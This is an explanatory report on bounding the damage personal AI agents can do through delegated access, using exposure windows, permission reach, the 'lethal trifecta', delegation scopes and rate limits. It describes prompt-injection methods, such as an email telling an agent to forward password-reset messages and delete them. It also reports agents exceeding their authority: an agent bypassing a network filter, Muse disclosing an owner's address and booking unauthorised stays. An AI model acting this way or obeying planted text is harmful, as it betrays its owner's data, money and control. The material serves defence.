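# Estimating the damage a personal AI agent can do before a human notices

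## What a personal agent can do alone, and how its damage is measured

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's own accounts and devices. It can answer the owner's mail, tidy files, book appointments and pay for things, often while the owner is asleep or busy. Shivam, in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, writes that a chatbot mostly produces text inside a conversation, while an agent plans the steps toward a goal and carries them out in outside services. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent may have sent a wrong email and two hundred more by the time the owner checks their phone.

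### The products in use

OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, came out in November 2025. It had more than 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by the time *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) surveyed its weaknesses. It runs on the owner's machine or in the cloud, with whatever restrictions the owner sets.

The large companies' products put far more people in the same position. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*). On 2 December it opened them to subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide, including the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland for the first time. In November, Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* announced that hundreds of millions of people in six countries would get a free update that lets the Gemini assistant carry out tasks. Google also offers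 Gemini Spark, which keeps working in Google's cloud when the owner's device is off, and Meta has Muse, which people reach through its own app or WhatsApp. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* adds Hermes to the list. The evidence here for xAI's Grok Bot and Anthropic's Claude Duet is thin. Palo Alto Collaboration Company (2026) named both as round-the-clock agents in a press release for a competing product.

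### How the agent acts

An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, the runtime. Suppose the owner types "clear out the old newsletters". The runtime sends the model this request, along with any standing instructions, the recent history and a list of available tools. The model writes a tool call, which is one request to an outside service, in this case to search the mailbox. The runtime carries out the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes another call, to delete a message, and the loop repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. Wang and colleagues describe this alternation of reasoning and acting in OpenClaw, along with a variant in which the model plans the whole task before it begins. The loop doesn't wait for a person unless someone has built in a pause.

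What an agent's calls can reach depends on delegated access, the permissions and credentials an owner gives the agent to act in the owner's name. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can connect to mail and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud and to files in Google Drive. With approval, it can also fill in logins from the owner's password vault and check out at a shop. Its catalogue of connectable apps grew from over 4,000 at launch to more than 10,000 plugins in December. Gemini can use saved passwords and payment cards and telephone a car dealership. An owner can also give OpenClaw access to the file system and command line.

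Owners do not always know how much access they have given an agent. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that the columnist Jason Aten found Muse could read all his text messages, although he believed he had refused it access. A Meta executive replied that message syncing is opt-in. Aten answered that a design that lets people opt in without noticing is still a bad design. His point matters for estimating damage, because the estimate has to start from the access the agent holds, whatever the owner remembers granting.

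By the companies' accounts, a personal agent can do less alone than its access suggests. OpenAI says the user reviews and approves every purchase. Google says Gemini asks for confirmation or pre-approval before it clicks "Buy", and the owner can set a hard spending cap. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that when a dot looks for useful updates nobody has requested, its research tools can read connected sources and save private notes, but cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. These research limits do not apply to work the owner has assigned.

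An assistant that asks about everything is of little use, so the makers let users turn the questions off. Google has an "Always allow" setting for routine actions such as adding cereal to a grocery order. Muse has a similar setting. When the YouTuber Matt Robb asked Muse to sell some items on Facebook Marketplace, it drafted a reply that gave his home address as the pickup point. Robb expected it to check with him before sending, but he had chosen "allow always" rather than "allow one time", so the agent sent the address to everyone who made an offer.

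### Five kinds of harmful action

Robb's case was a disclosure. Nearly everything that can go wrong through an owner's accounts falls under one of five kinds of action.

- Sending: a message goes out in the owner's name that the owner would not have sent. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* gives the example of a dot that haggles over an internet bill and threatens to cancel the service.
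- Disclosing: information reaches somebody who should not have it.
- Deleting: mail, files or records disappear or get overwritten, as when an OpenClaw agent deleted mail from its owner's inbox in February 2026.
- Spending: the agent buys, transfers, subscribes or cancels at the owner's cost. A dot can make approved purchases with cards that shop websites already hold, so a rule that covers only OpenAI's own wallet leaves a gap.
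- Changing access: the agent alters who or what can get in, for instance by making a folder public, adding a forwarding rule to the mailbox or connecting a new app.

Unlike the other categories, changing access often causes no immediate loss. The loss comes later and can continue after the agent has stopped, since a forwarding rule, for example, stays active. The categories also overlap. Robb's agent sent and disclosed in the same tool call. Such a call should count once, with a loss that covers both.

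### Three causes

The agent may simply make a mistake, such as picking the wrong recipient or pursuing a legitimate goal through a shortcut that nobody would have allowed. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* mentions 53 cases, acknowledged by OpenAI, in which agents in research and evaluation work uploaded user-provided images to outside hosting sites as unlisted links. Google says extensive testing has not eliminated all mistakes in its own product.

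The problem can also lie in the instructions or permissions the owner gives. "Clean up my inbox" can mean archive or delete. A permission can cover more than the owner thought, as Robb's did. An instruction can also get lost. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the runtime may shorten the older text, which can remove an early rule such as "ask me before you delete anything".

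Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that makes an agent follow an outsider's instructions. It works because the owner's request and the material the agent reads are in the same block of text, and the model can't reliably tell a command from a quotation. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarize a webpage where hidden text tells it to reveal what else is in its context. Once the agent complies, it is no longer following the owner's request. The outsider doesn't need a password, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. If the agent has access to mail, an email is enough.

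The damage estimate depends on the cause. An agent that makes a mistake damages whatever its task touches, so past tasks are some guide to the loss. An agent that has lost an instruction tends to repeat the same wrong action at full speed, because it detects no problem. With prompt injection, an adversary chooses the action, and it seems prudent to assume that they will choose a very damaging one.

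### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the agent's first harmful action to the moment a stop takes effect. Five moments mark it out:

1. The first harmful action.
2. The first visible sign, such as an alert from the bank or a puzzled reply from a friend.
3. Notice, when a person or a monitor (a program or model that watches the agent's actions) registers that something is wrong.
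4. The stop order.
5. The effective stop, after which no further harmful action completes.

The window for damage lasts until someone stops the agent, which can be long after someone notices the problem. In an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, an agent got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The agent was in a training run with professional staff on hand, so only the timings carry over to personal agents. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and people were unsure whether they should stop the run. Someone ended it by hand about 150 minutes after the alert, in a window of some 165 minutes.

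OpenAI has since worked on the last step, stopping the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for the company's research workloads that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A dot's owner can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, and the December update added a view of what the dot is working on and a way to stop tasks. These controls help only if the owner is awake and watching.

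Halting the model does not necessarily stop the actions it has started. An agent with a command line can start a script in one tool call, and the script may keep deleting data after the model halts. A message scheduled for 7 a.m. will still go out unless the stop procedure also cancels it.

### The damage sum and its simple bound

Severity is the loss that one harmful action causes, in money or on a stated scale. Let N be the number of harmful actions the agent completes before the effective stop, and s₁, s₂, …, s_N their severities. The damage D is their sum:

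D = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N

Nobody knows these terms in advance, but three numbers are enough to bound them. If the agent completes at most r actions a minute, the window lasts W minutes, and no single action costs more than s_max, then N cannot exceed r × W, and

D ≤ r × W × s_max

An agent that deletes 20 messages a minute for 15 minutes deletes 300 messages. If the most valuable of them would cost $10 to lose, the damage is at most $3,000. The actual damage will usually be well below that, because $3,000 is the total only if every deletion does as much harm as the worst one.

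Wrong inputs can also make the bound too low. The rate r has to be the highest the agent can reach, because the agent can exceed its average from a quiet week. The rate and the severity also have to use the same unit. Many services accept a single request that empties a whole folder, so one tool call can remove 5,000 messages. In that case, either r must count messages or s_max must be the value of the whole folder. Using the rate of calls with the value of one message would understate the maximum damage.

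The severity of each action must also include only the loss it adds to the damage from earlier actions. Deleting either a file or its backup does little harm while the other copy exists. If the agent deletes both, the second deletion destroys the last copy, so its severity is the loss of the whole file.

The sum is a gross figure. Residual loss is what remains after the owner has undone or recovered everything they can. If the owner restores 280 of the 300 messages from the bin, the residual loss is the value of the other 20 plus the morning the owner spent on the recovery.

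### Ceiling, quantile and expected value

The $3,000 holds for a window of 15 minutes. But the window is not fixed, and once its length varies there are at least three different numbers that somebody could mean by "the damage". Take the same agent and suppose, purely for illustration, that its faults run on for the following times:

| Length of window | Share of faults | Deletions at 20 a minute |
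|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 90% | 40 |
| 15 minutes | 9% | 300 |
| 8 hours (owner asleep) | 1% | 9,600 |

The worst-case ceiling is a value the damage cannot exceed, even in unlikely cases. Here it is 9,600 deletions, or the size of the mailbox if that is smaller. A high quantile is a value that the damage stays at or below in a stated share of cases. The 95% quantile here is 300 deletions. The expected value is the average over all cases, weighted by probability, which here is 36 + 27 + 96 = 159 deletions.

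None of the three measures can replace another. The expected value of 159 deletions doesn't match the damage from any actual fault, and 60% of it comes from the one fault in a hundred that runs all night. The quantile of 300 would be the same if the long window were eight days instead of eight hours. All of these figures are per fault. If a fault occurs on one night in a hundred, the expected damage per night falls to about 1.6 deletions and the 95% quantile per night falls to zero, but neither figure shows how bad a bad night can get. A figure for an agent's damage therefore needs a label giving which of the three measures it is and whether it is per action, per fault or per night.

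An owner who could not survive a large loss wants to know the maximum possible damage. An insurer who covers ten thousand owners can work mostly from the expected damage, at least as long as the faults don't all happen at once.

There are four main ways to estimate the damage, and they don't all produce the same kind of figure. The permissions approach lists everything the agent could affect with its access, called its blast radius, and lowers the ceiling on damage by removing access. The budget approach caps the number of actions, or their total cost or risk, so the ceiling holds even when the agent has broad access. The probability approach estimates how often harmful actions occur and how much damage they do, which gives an expected value and, with enough data, a quantile. The detection approach estimates how long a fault runs before a monitor or a person stops it. It usually gives an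 average or a quantile, because a monitor that might miss a fault cannot by itself guarantee a ceiling.

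## Bounding damage by what the agent is permitted to reach

An agent that has no access to the tax folder cannot leak it, however badly the model behaves. With the permissions approach, the owner therefore needs to know only what the agent's access would let it affect, not how often it goes wrong or how soon anyone would notice.

### The case for starting from access

The case for limiting what an agent can reach rests on the expectation that some harmful action will get through. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses prompt injection as an example. An attacker might trick an agent that can send mail into sending documents to a stranger, but an agent with no way to send anything can't do this, whatever text it reads. The paper cites the Gray Swan IPI Arena, a prompt injection test in which planted instructions worked on all 13 leading models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000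 attacks.

An attack success rate of 0.5% offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 emails would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist a close copy, but an attacker can change the wording. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison makes the same complaint about filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

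Live agents also fail in more ordinary settings. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers used, and sometimes attacked, agents that had email, chat, files and a command line. It documents eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people who were not their owners and agents that disclosed data. The researchers picked these cases as examples, so they are evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often.

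If some fault is going to get through, only enforced limits reduce the blast radius. Software outside the model applies these limits, so they hold even after the model has gone wrong. For example, a mail service can refuse delete requests from the agent. An instruction such as "Always ask before deleting" gives no such guarantee, because the model can ignore it or lose it.

The blast radius gives a ceiling on the damage D from the previous section. Write B for the blast radius and v(x) for the most that the agent could cost the owner through item x, counting no loss twice:

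D ≤ the sum of v(x) over every x in B

This bound does not depend on the action rate or the length of the exposure window. If a mailbox holds 6,000 messages, each worth at most $10, an agent with permission to delete them can destroy at most $60,000 worth of mail, whether it runs unnoticed for one night or throughout a two-week holiday. If the owner withdraws the delete permission, the bound on damage from deletion falls to zero.

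### The lethal trifecta

Willison's rule concerns one kind of harm, the theft of private data, and it is the best-known use of this way of thinking. He coined the term "prompt injection", and his "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

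To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs untrusted content that carries an instruction to the agent, private data the agent can fetch, and an outside channel through which the agent can send it. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails, even if the model would follow the instruction.

The outside channel is the easiest to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft by mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the channel the data left through. That is some evidence for the permissions approach, since the vendors could not make the model reliably ignore the planted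 text.

They can only do this for products they control. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, which lets users mix tools from different makers. A user can then assemble the whole trifecta even if no single maker built it. Willison advises such users to avoid the combination entirely. He has kept applying the test, and his *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* include some on 2026 products such as ChatGPT Work.

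The advice is hard to follow for a personal agent because an ordinary mailbox has everything on the list: it holds private data, anyone who knows the address can put text in it, and the agent can send messages from it. Willison gives the example of an email with instructions for the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages to a new address and then delete them.

The rule doesn't cover harm other than theft. An agent that can read mail from strangers and delete files, but has no outside channel, satisfies the rule and can still wipe the files. A full estimate needs a list of everything the agent can do.

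### Listing what an agent can reach

Each entry in such a list is a permission scope, a named kind of access to one service, such as reading mail without being able to send it. The list has to follow each service's own scopes, because services divide their permissions differently and some combine reading, sending and deleting in a single scope.

Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes owners of Muse and similar agents handing over email logins, card details, files, stored passwords, and in some cases control of the mouse and keyboard. The table lists what these permissions allow directly and what other access they can lead to.

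| Permission | Direct effect | What it can open |
|---|---|---|
| Mail: read | Disclosure of any message or attachment | Accounts that send reset links or login codes to this address |
| Mail: send | Messages in the owner's name | A channel out for data; favours from people who trust the owner |
| Mail: delete | Loss of messages | Concealment, if the agent deletes a security alert |
| Mail: change settings | A new forwarding rule | Copies of future mail, even after the agent stops |
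| Files: read | Disclosure of documents | Accounts whose passwords or backup codes are in a file |
| Files: edit, delete or share | Loss or publication of documents | Access for anyone who has a shared link |
| Phone notifications: read | Disclosure of whatever appears on screen | Codes that arrive by text; messages in apps the owner never connected |
| Saved passwords: fill in | Entry to each saved site | Everything the owner can do on those sites |
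| Payment card or shop login | Purchases | Order history, home address, other saved cards |
| Screen, mouse and keyboard | Anything the owner can do while logged in | Most of the rows above |

The row on notifications comes from a real case. Meta's Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not knowingly connected to Muse. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Reuters then reproduced the access, working with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* explains that Muse read the messages through notification permissions on Android and through accessibility and screenshot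 tools on a Mac. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

The Signal messages were readable on the device without breaking the app's encryption, and a permission that did not name Signal covered them. Meta says that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, and Google says that Android users must deliberately grant notification access. Even so, the agent's list of connected apps would not have included Signal, so an owner listing what the agent can reach should start from the permission settings of the phone or computer. Apple tightened the Mac's controls in a test version of macOS on 16 November, but permissions that users had already granted stay in effect.

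### Following reach from account to account

The right-hand column of the table matters most for mail, because many services treat control of an email address as proof of identity. Anyone who can read the mailbox, including an agent, can read the links these services send for resetting a forgotten password and the one-time codes they may send when a login looks suspicious.

In September 2026, Business Insider reported that Instinct, a personal assistant people use by text message, had taken a one-time code from a user's Gmail. An agent with permission to read email can get such a code even if the owner never gave it any access to the account the code opens.

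In May 2026, attackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to change the email address on file for prominent Instagram accounts, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. The confirmation code and the reset link then went to the attackers, who took over the accounts. The chatbot was not a personal agent, but anyone who controls the recovery address can take over an account in the same way. The Decoder suggests that the change should have required a confirmation sent to the original address or to a device the owner had already verified. If an agent can read the original mailbox, only the device confirmation still protects the owner.

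Reach therefore has to include accounts that the agent can get into, as well as those the owner connected. An owner can work this out in repeated passes:

1. List every account, saved login and device permission that the agent can use now.
2. Add each account that somebody could enter with what the list already exposes, whether that is a password, a reset link or a code.
3. Repeat the second step with the longer list until it adds nothing.

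Suppose an owner connects only a mailbox. A shop and a cloud storage service both send reset links there, so the first pass adds both to the list of accounts the agent can reach. The shop has a saved card, so the agent can also spend money. The storage account contains a file of backup codes for a social network, so the next pass adds the social network. The owner's bank stays off the list because it texts its codes to the owner's phone. If the owner then grants the seemingly minor permission to read phone notifications, the agent can see those codes, and the bank joins the list.

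This list can be too long for a very limited agent. An agent that can read mail but has no browser and no way to send anything can't use a reset link it sees. If it also has an outside channel, a prompt injection can make it send the link to an attacker, who can open it in a browser. The trifecta can therefore give an attacker access to every account that can be reset through the mailbox, as well as to the mail itself.

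### Refusals by services, and data that stays behind

A service can also block an agent, even one that has the owner's password, provided it recognises the agent. *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* (McKay, 2026) reports that Charles Schwab, the American brokerage, and some US banks block Muse from moving clients' money. Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said that neither the firm nor the client could control the agent and that it was unclear who would be liable for a mistake. Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, according to Hindustan Times. Wurster receives a weekly count of the agents that Schwab has detected and rejected. It has not reached the hundreds, but it would not include an agent that Schwab mistook for the client.

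Withdrawing a permission is less effective than never granting it. Three hours after Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, it sent her a summary of her emails. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that the connection was off. Instinct had kept copies of her emails to search later, and the latest one dated from before she disconnected it.

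Her decision reduced what Instinct could read from then on, and an agent without access to Gmail can't delete anything there. But Instinct could still disclose every message it had already copied. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says in Boston 25 News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* advises people who give up an agent to wipe its memory as well as disconnect their accounts. An owner estimating the damage should count data the agent has stored as reachable until somebody deletes it.

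### The Agentic Principal Chain

So far the list describes one agent with fixed permissions. But an agent may hand part of a job to another agent, and actions that are harmless individually may do harm together. Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain (APC) is a method for controlling both delegation and combined actions. He designed it for companies, but a personal agent that passes a travel booking to a helper agent has the same structure.

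A principal is any human or agent that holds authority in the session. The human is p₀, the main agent is p₁, and any sub-agents are p₂, p₃ and so on. Every tool call goes through a gateway outside the model. The gateway keeps the record of permissions and refuses any call that fails a check. The limits are enforced because the model can't edit this record.

Each principal has a scope S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources it may touch, such as particular folders. A is the set of action types it may use, such as reading or sending, and D the classes of data it may handle. X lists combinations of action types that the session must not contain. When one principal delegates to another, the gateway computes the new scope from the parent's scope and the scope of the helper's role:

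S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The helper keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that both scopes allow, and it inherits every ban from both. Delegation can therefore never add permissions or remove bans.

The session also has a delegation budget, which limits the number of times authority may pass from one agent to the next, the total blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of domains, and computing cost. The agent can't renegotiate these six limits, and they can only go down along the chain. The limit on total blast radius is a cumulative risk budget.

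To define the blast radius, somebody first gives each resource r a value blast(r) between 0 and 1. Let β_max be a principal's ceiling and β_consumed the amount that the session has used up. Then

BR_max = R ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed}

A principal can reach a resource if the resource is in its scope and the resource's value is no more than the principal's remaining budget. Suppose an assistant's scope contains a calendar (0.1), a newsletter folder (0.25) and a tax folder (0.6). Its ceiling is 0.8 and it has used 0.5. With 0.3 left, it can reach the calendar and the newsletters but not the tax folder. The definition somewhat overstates what the agent can still do, because it counts the calendar and the newsletters as reachable even though reaching both would use 0.35.

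Muruaga proves that this set cannot grow along the chain. The helper's resources are a subset of its parent's, because the gateway computed them as an intersection. The helper's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and it starts with the parent's consumption already counted, so its remaining budget is no larger. Any resource that fits in the helper's budget therefore also fits in the parent's. This means the parent can reach everything the helper can, and the same argument applies at every later step. If the assistant in the example hands over to a helper with a ceiling of 0.7, the helper has 0.2 left and can reach only the calendar.

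Each helper must inherit the consumption so far, because otherwise an agent could refresh its budget by delegating. With that inheritance, an attacker who captures a helper gets no more than that helper's scope and remaining budget. But the proof allows the reach to stay the same at every step, so a chain in which each agent passes on everything it has satisfies the theorem without providing any containment. The proof also takes the listed resources and their values as given. If a mailbox is assigned a low value because its messages are dull, the result will carry that error, even if access to the mailbox gives access to the owner's bank account.

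### Banning combinations

An agent with permission to read confidential files and to email outsiders can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga addresses this with a set X of pairs of action types that an agent can't combine in one session. The gateway records which action types the session has used. If X contains the pair "read confidential" and "send outside", the gateway refuses either one once the agent has done the other. This remedy is milder than Willison's because the owner doesn't have to give up either tool.

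If every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types, and X contains such a pair for each outcome, then the ban provably prevents any sequence of allowed actions from producing a forbidden outcome, because the gateway refuses whichever action would complete the pair. This holds only if the gateway checks actions one at a time. Otherwise, two helpers could complete a pair by acting simultaneously.

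Some leaks avoid every banned pair. An agent might read a file, copy the text into another document and send that document to an internal contact. To stop these leaks, the gateway can ban ordered sequences of three or more actions. But some legitimate jobs, such as sending a tax file to the owner's accountant, require a banned pair. Muruaga lets the owner declare an exception before the session begins. While the exception applies, the ban on that pair no longer stops mail to other addresses, so the gateway has to rely on its remaining checks. One compares each action with the declared task. Another requires a single-use human approval when an action scores high enough on irreversibility, blast radius and sensitivity.

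The system's record of past actions covers only one session. In Muruaga's own tests, an attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in the next. This is a considerable gap for an assistant that keeps its memory between sessions.

### What happened when the model had already failed

Most tests of prompt injection measure both whether the model obeys the attacker and whether anything stops it when it does. Muruaga tested only the second. He used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated tasks in an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the benchmark's own attack call into the run as if the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had written it, so the model had no chance to resist. The test covered 609 pairs of a user task and an attack, each with and without APC.

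| Type of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration (sending data or money out) | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% in all four domains |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The rates without APC are below 100% because some inserted calls had nothing to act on, for example when the agent had not yet read the data the attack targeted.

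The zero for exfiltration is a strong result, but the theorem predicts it if the list of bans is complete, so the test mainly confirms that the list was complete for these attacks. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Progent, a rival system that also enforces permissions outside the model, reached zero on AgentDojo too when people wrote its rules by hand. The result therefore seems to come more from enforcing careful rules in general than from this particular design.

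Destruction and manipulation were harder to stop because they often take only one action. Eighteen of the 609 attacks succeeded. In fourteen, the attack was of the same type as the user's task, and most of these created a false calendar event when the agent was already supposed to be writing to the calendar. The other four were deletions, which succeeded because nobody had banned reading followed by deleting.

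Muruaga measured the loss of usefulness separately, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs. Completion of the user's task fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human approved the actions that only needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them all. In the travel tasks, completion did not fall measurably with approvals, but in banking it fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approvals and to 50.0% without them. The checks were fast, with 99% taking no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an idle laptop processor.

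All of these benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga devised the adaptive attacks himself. The inserted call always came right after the first legitimate step, so the main test provides little evidence about attacks spread over many turns.

### Where the permissions bound is weak

A person has to choose the blast values. Muruaga would derive them from documents companies already keep, such as asset classifications and analyses of what an outage would cost, but hardly any household has these. The values also have no unit, so converting a ceiling of 0.8 into dollars requires a separate estimate of severity, which is particularly hard to make for a single leak. Labeling actions also takes judgment. On a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because two tools that export data were labeled "write" instead of "send outside". With the right labels, a ban already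 in place would have stopped these attacks.

An agent can also do harm using only the actions it is permitted to take. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks that did direct harm still worked with every ban in force, because each needed only one permitted action. Agents can also take wrong actions without an attacker. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* says the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that Instinct sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was innocuous, but she disconnected her mail anyway. IBTimes UK writes that a Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation. In the Marketplace sale from the previous section, Boston 25 News reports, Muse gave out Matt Robb's home address, and a stranger to whom it had written "Yep, I'm here!" ended up outside his house late at night. Muse needed only permission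 to message buyers to do this.

These cases are consistent with the bound, which already includes unwanted emails if the agent can send email. But they show that the bound may be far too high to be useful. If tracing the agent's access through the owner's accounts leads to the bank, the bound is the bank balance plus the worst consequences of every message the owner has ever stored. The owner then learns only that an agent with such broad access could damage nearly everything.

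Granting an agent less access limits the damage it can do, but it also makes the agent less useful. Without a calendar or a credit card, these agents are "little more than a glorified chatbot", according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. Veronica Rivera, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Boston 25 News that both the help and the risk depend on what the owner gives the agent access to.

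Still, a permission that adds a lot of potential damage may add little usefulness. An agent that sorts mail needs to read and move it, but can do nearly all of that work without permission to delete it permanently. An agent that drafts replies saves most of the typing even if the owner presses "send". The easiest way to limit the damage may be for the owner to move the recovery address for the bank and other important accounts to a second mailbox that the agent can't read, which requires no change to the agent. The agent will miss an occasional login code, but it won't be able to get into those accounts by resetting their passwords through email.

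A list of permissions helps least in bounding the damage an agent can do by sending messages. An agent can delete no more messages than the mailbox holds, but permission to write to the owner's contacts limits only who can receive messages in the owner's name, not how many they get.

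## Bounding damage with rate limits and budgets

To bound the damage from sending, the permission to send needs a numerical limit. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent may take in a given period. An action budget caps the total number, cost, or risk of its actions over a task or a period.

### The case for capping the total

An agent can do a lot of harm through actions that are each allowed. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks after an online service. An attacker plants text in a log the agent reads, telling it to restart the service. The agent has permission to do that, and one restart causes only a small interruption. But if the agent keeps restarting the service, nobody can use it. A rule that checks each restart separately would not prevent this, because it would allow every restart on the same grounds as the first.

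Even without an attacker, an agent can cause harm by repeating an action that would be fine once. Suppose an owner asks an agent to chase a late refund, and it sends the shop a polite reminder every ten minutes through an eight-hour night, for a total of 48 reminders.

A cap works without anyone judging whether the agent has gone wrong. A limit of ten messages stops the eleventh whether the cause is a mistake, a lost instruction or a prompt injection. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that every control should hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent, and recommends rate limits, budget caps and circuit breakers (automatic shut-offs). The framework is for agents that manage clusters of servers, and the paper offers no measurements as evidence for it. One of its points still applies to a mailbox. If only the agent's usual gateway enforces a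 limit, an agent that obtains a login can avoid the limit by calling the service directly, so the service should enforce it too.

The cap has to apply before the action, because adding up the harm afterwards doesn't bring back a sent message.

### Risk-based access control

Du and colleagues trace the idea of limiting accumulated risk to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. Ordinary access control allows or denies a request based on who is asking and for what. JASON proposed also considering how much risk is acceptable.

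In the version that Du and colleagues apply to agents, software scores the risk of each access, adds the score to a running total, and compares that total with a threshold for the task or the person. An access that would be allowed early in the day can then be refused later, when the total is higher.

Few organisations adopted the idea. Later research was mostly about pricing single accesses, and little of it led to working systems. Du and colleagues suggest that the older methods were good enough for people, who mostly act in good faith, fear the consequences if they don't, and can do only a limited amount in an hour. Agents work much faster and have no such fear. This is plausible, but risk-based control may also have failed to spread because the prices are hard to set, and they are no easier to set for agents.

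### Token buckets and fixed windows

The simplest limits count actions and leave risk out. A common way to enforce a rate is the token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens an hour. Each action uses up one token, and when the bucket is empty the software refuses the action or makes it wait. Over a period of T hours, the agent can use the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, at most b, plus those that arrived since, at most rT. So the number of actions N satisfies

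N ≤ b + rT

A bucket that holds 10 tokens and refills at 6 an hour lets the agent send 10 messages at once, which is enough for most errands, and at most 10 + 6 × 8 = 58 over an eight-hour night. The unrestricted agent in the first section's example deleted 20 messages a minute, or 9,600 over the same period. If each message can cost at most $10, the bucket reduces the maximum damage for the night from $96,000 to $580.

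Another common design counts actions in fixed windows, for example 60 messages per clock hour. It is easy to program but can allow twice its limit in a short time. An agent can send 60 messages at 10:59 and another 60 at 11:00, when the counter resets. Limiting the number of messages sent in any 60-minute period prevents this.

A token bucket has no reset, but bursts can still push it over its nominal rate. A bucket that holds 60 tokens and refills at 60 an hour also lets 120 messages through in the first hour. To keep every hour at 60 or fewer, the burst size b plus the hourly refill r must be no more than 60, as with a burst of 10 and a refill of 50.

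If a daily limit resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong at 11 p.m. can use up two days' allowance before the owner wakes. Simply moving the reset to breakfast time limits the agent to one day's allowance overnight.

### How a budget differs from a rate

The bound from a rate limit keeps growing for as long as nobody stops the agent. With the bucket above, a two-week holiday allows 10 + 6 × 336 = 2,026 messages. A budget of 100 messages allows 100, however long the owner is away, but an agent sending 20 a minute can use it up in five minutes. With a budget of K actions and a token bucket together,

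D ≤ min(K, b + rT) × s_max

where s_max is again the most that one action can cost. In the example, the agent would need 15 hours to use up its 100 messages, so the owner has most of a day to notice before reaching even this ceiling. A budget that refills every day is really a rate limit with a long window, and the holiday problem comes back.

As in the simple bound, a sending limit should count recipients, not calls. Rate limits and budgets also get in the way of legitimate work. An owner who wants 5,000 old newsletters moved to the bin needs an agent that can make 5,000 moves, but the same owner might want no more than 20 permanent deletions. A single cap on "actions" would either block the moves or allow too many deletions.

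Most of the limits that makers of consumer assistants document are on spending. Of the two controls described in the first section, Google's cap limits total spending, while OpenAI's requires the user to approve each purchase, so the user has to keep track of the total. There is little evidence that these products cap the number of messages, deletions or total actions. Until a maker publishes such a cap, an owner estimating the damage should assume there is none, apart from limits set by other companies, such as a card's credit limit or a mail provider's sending quota.

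### RATION: setting limits for each task

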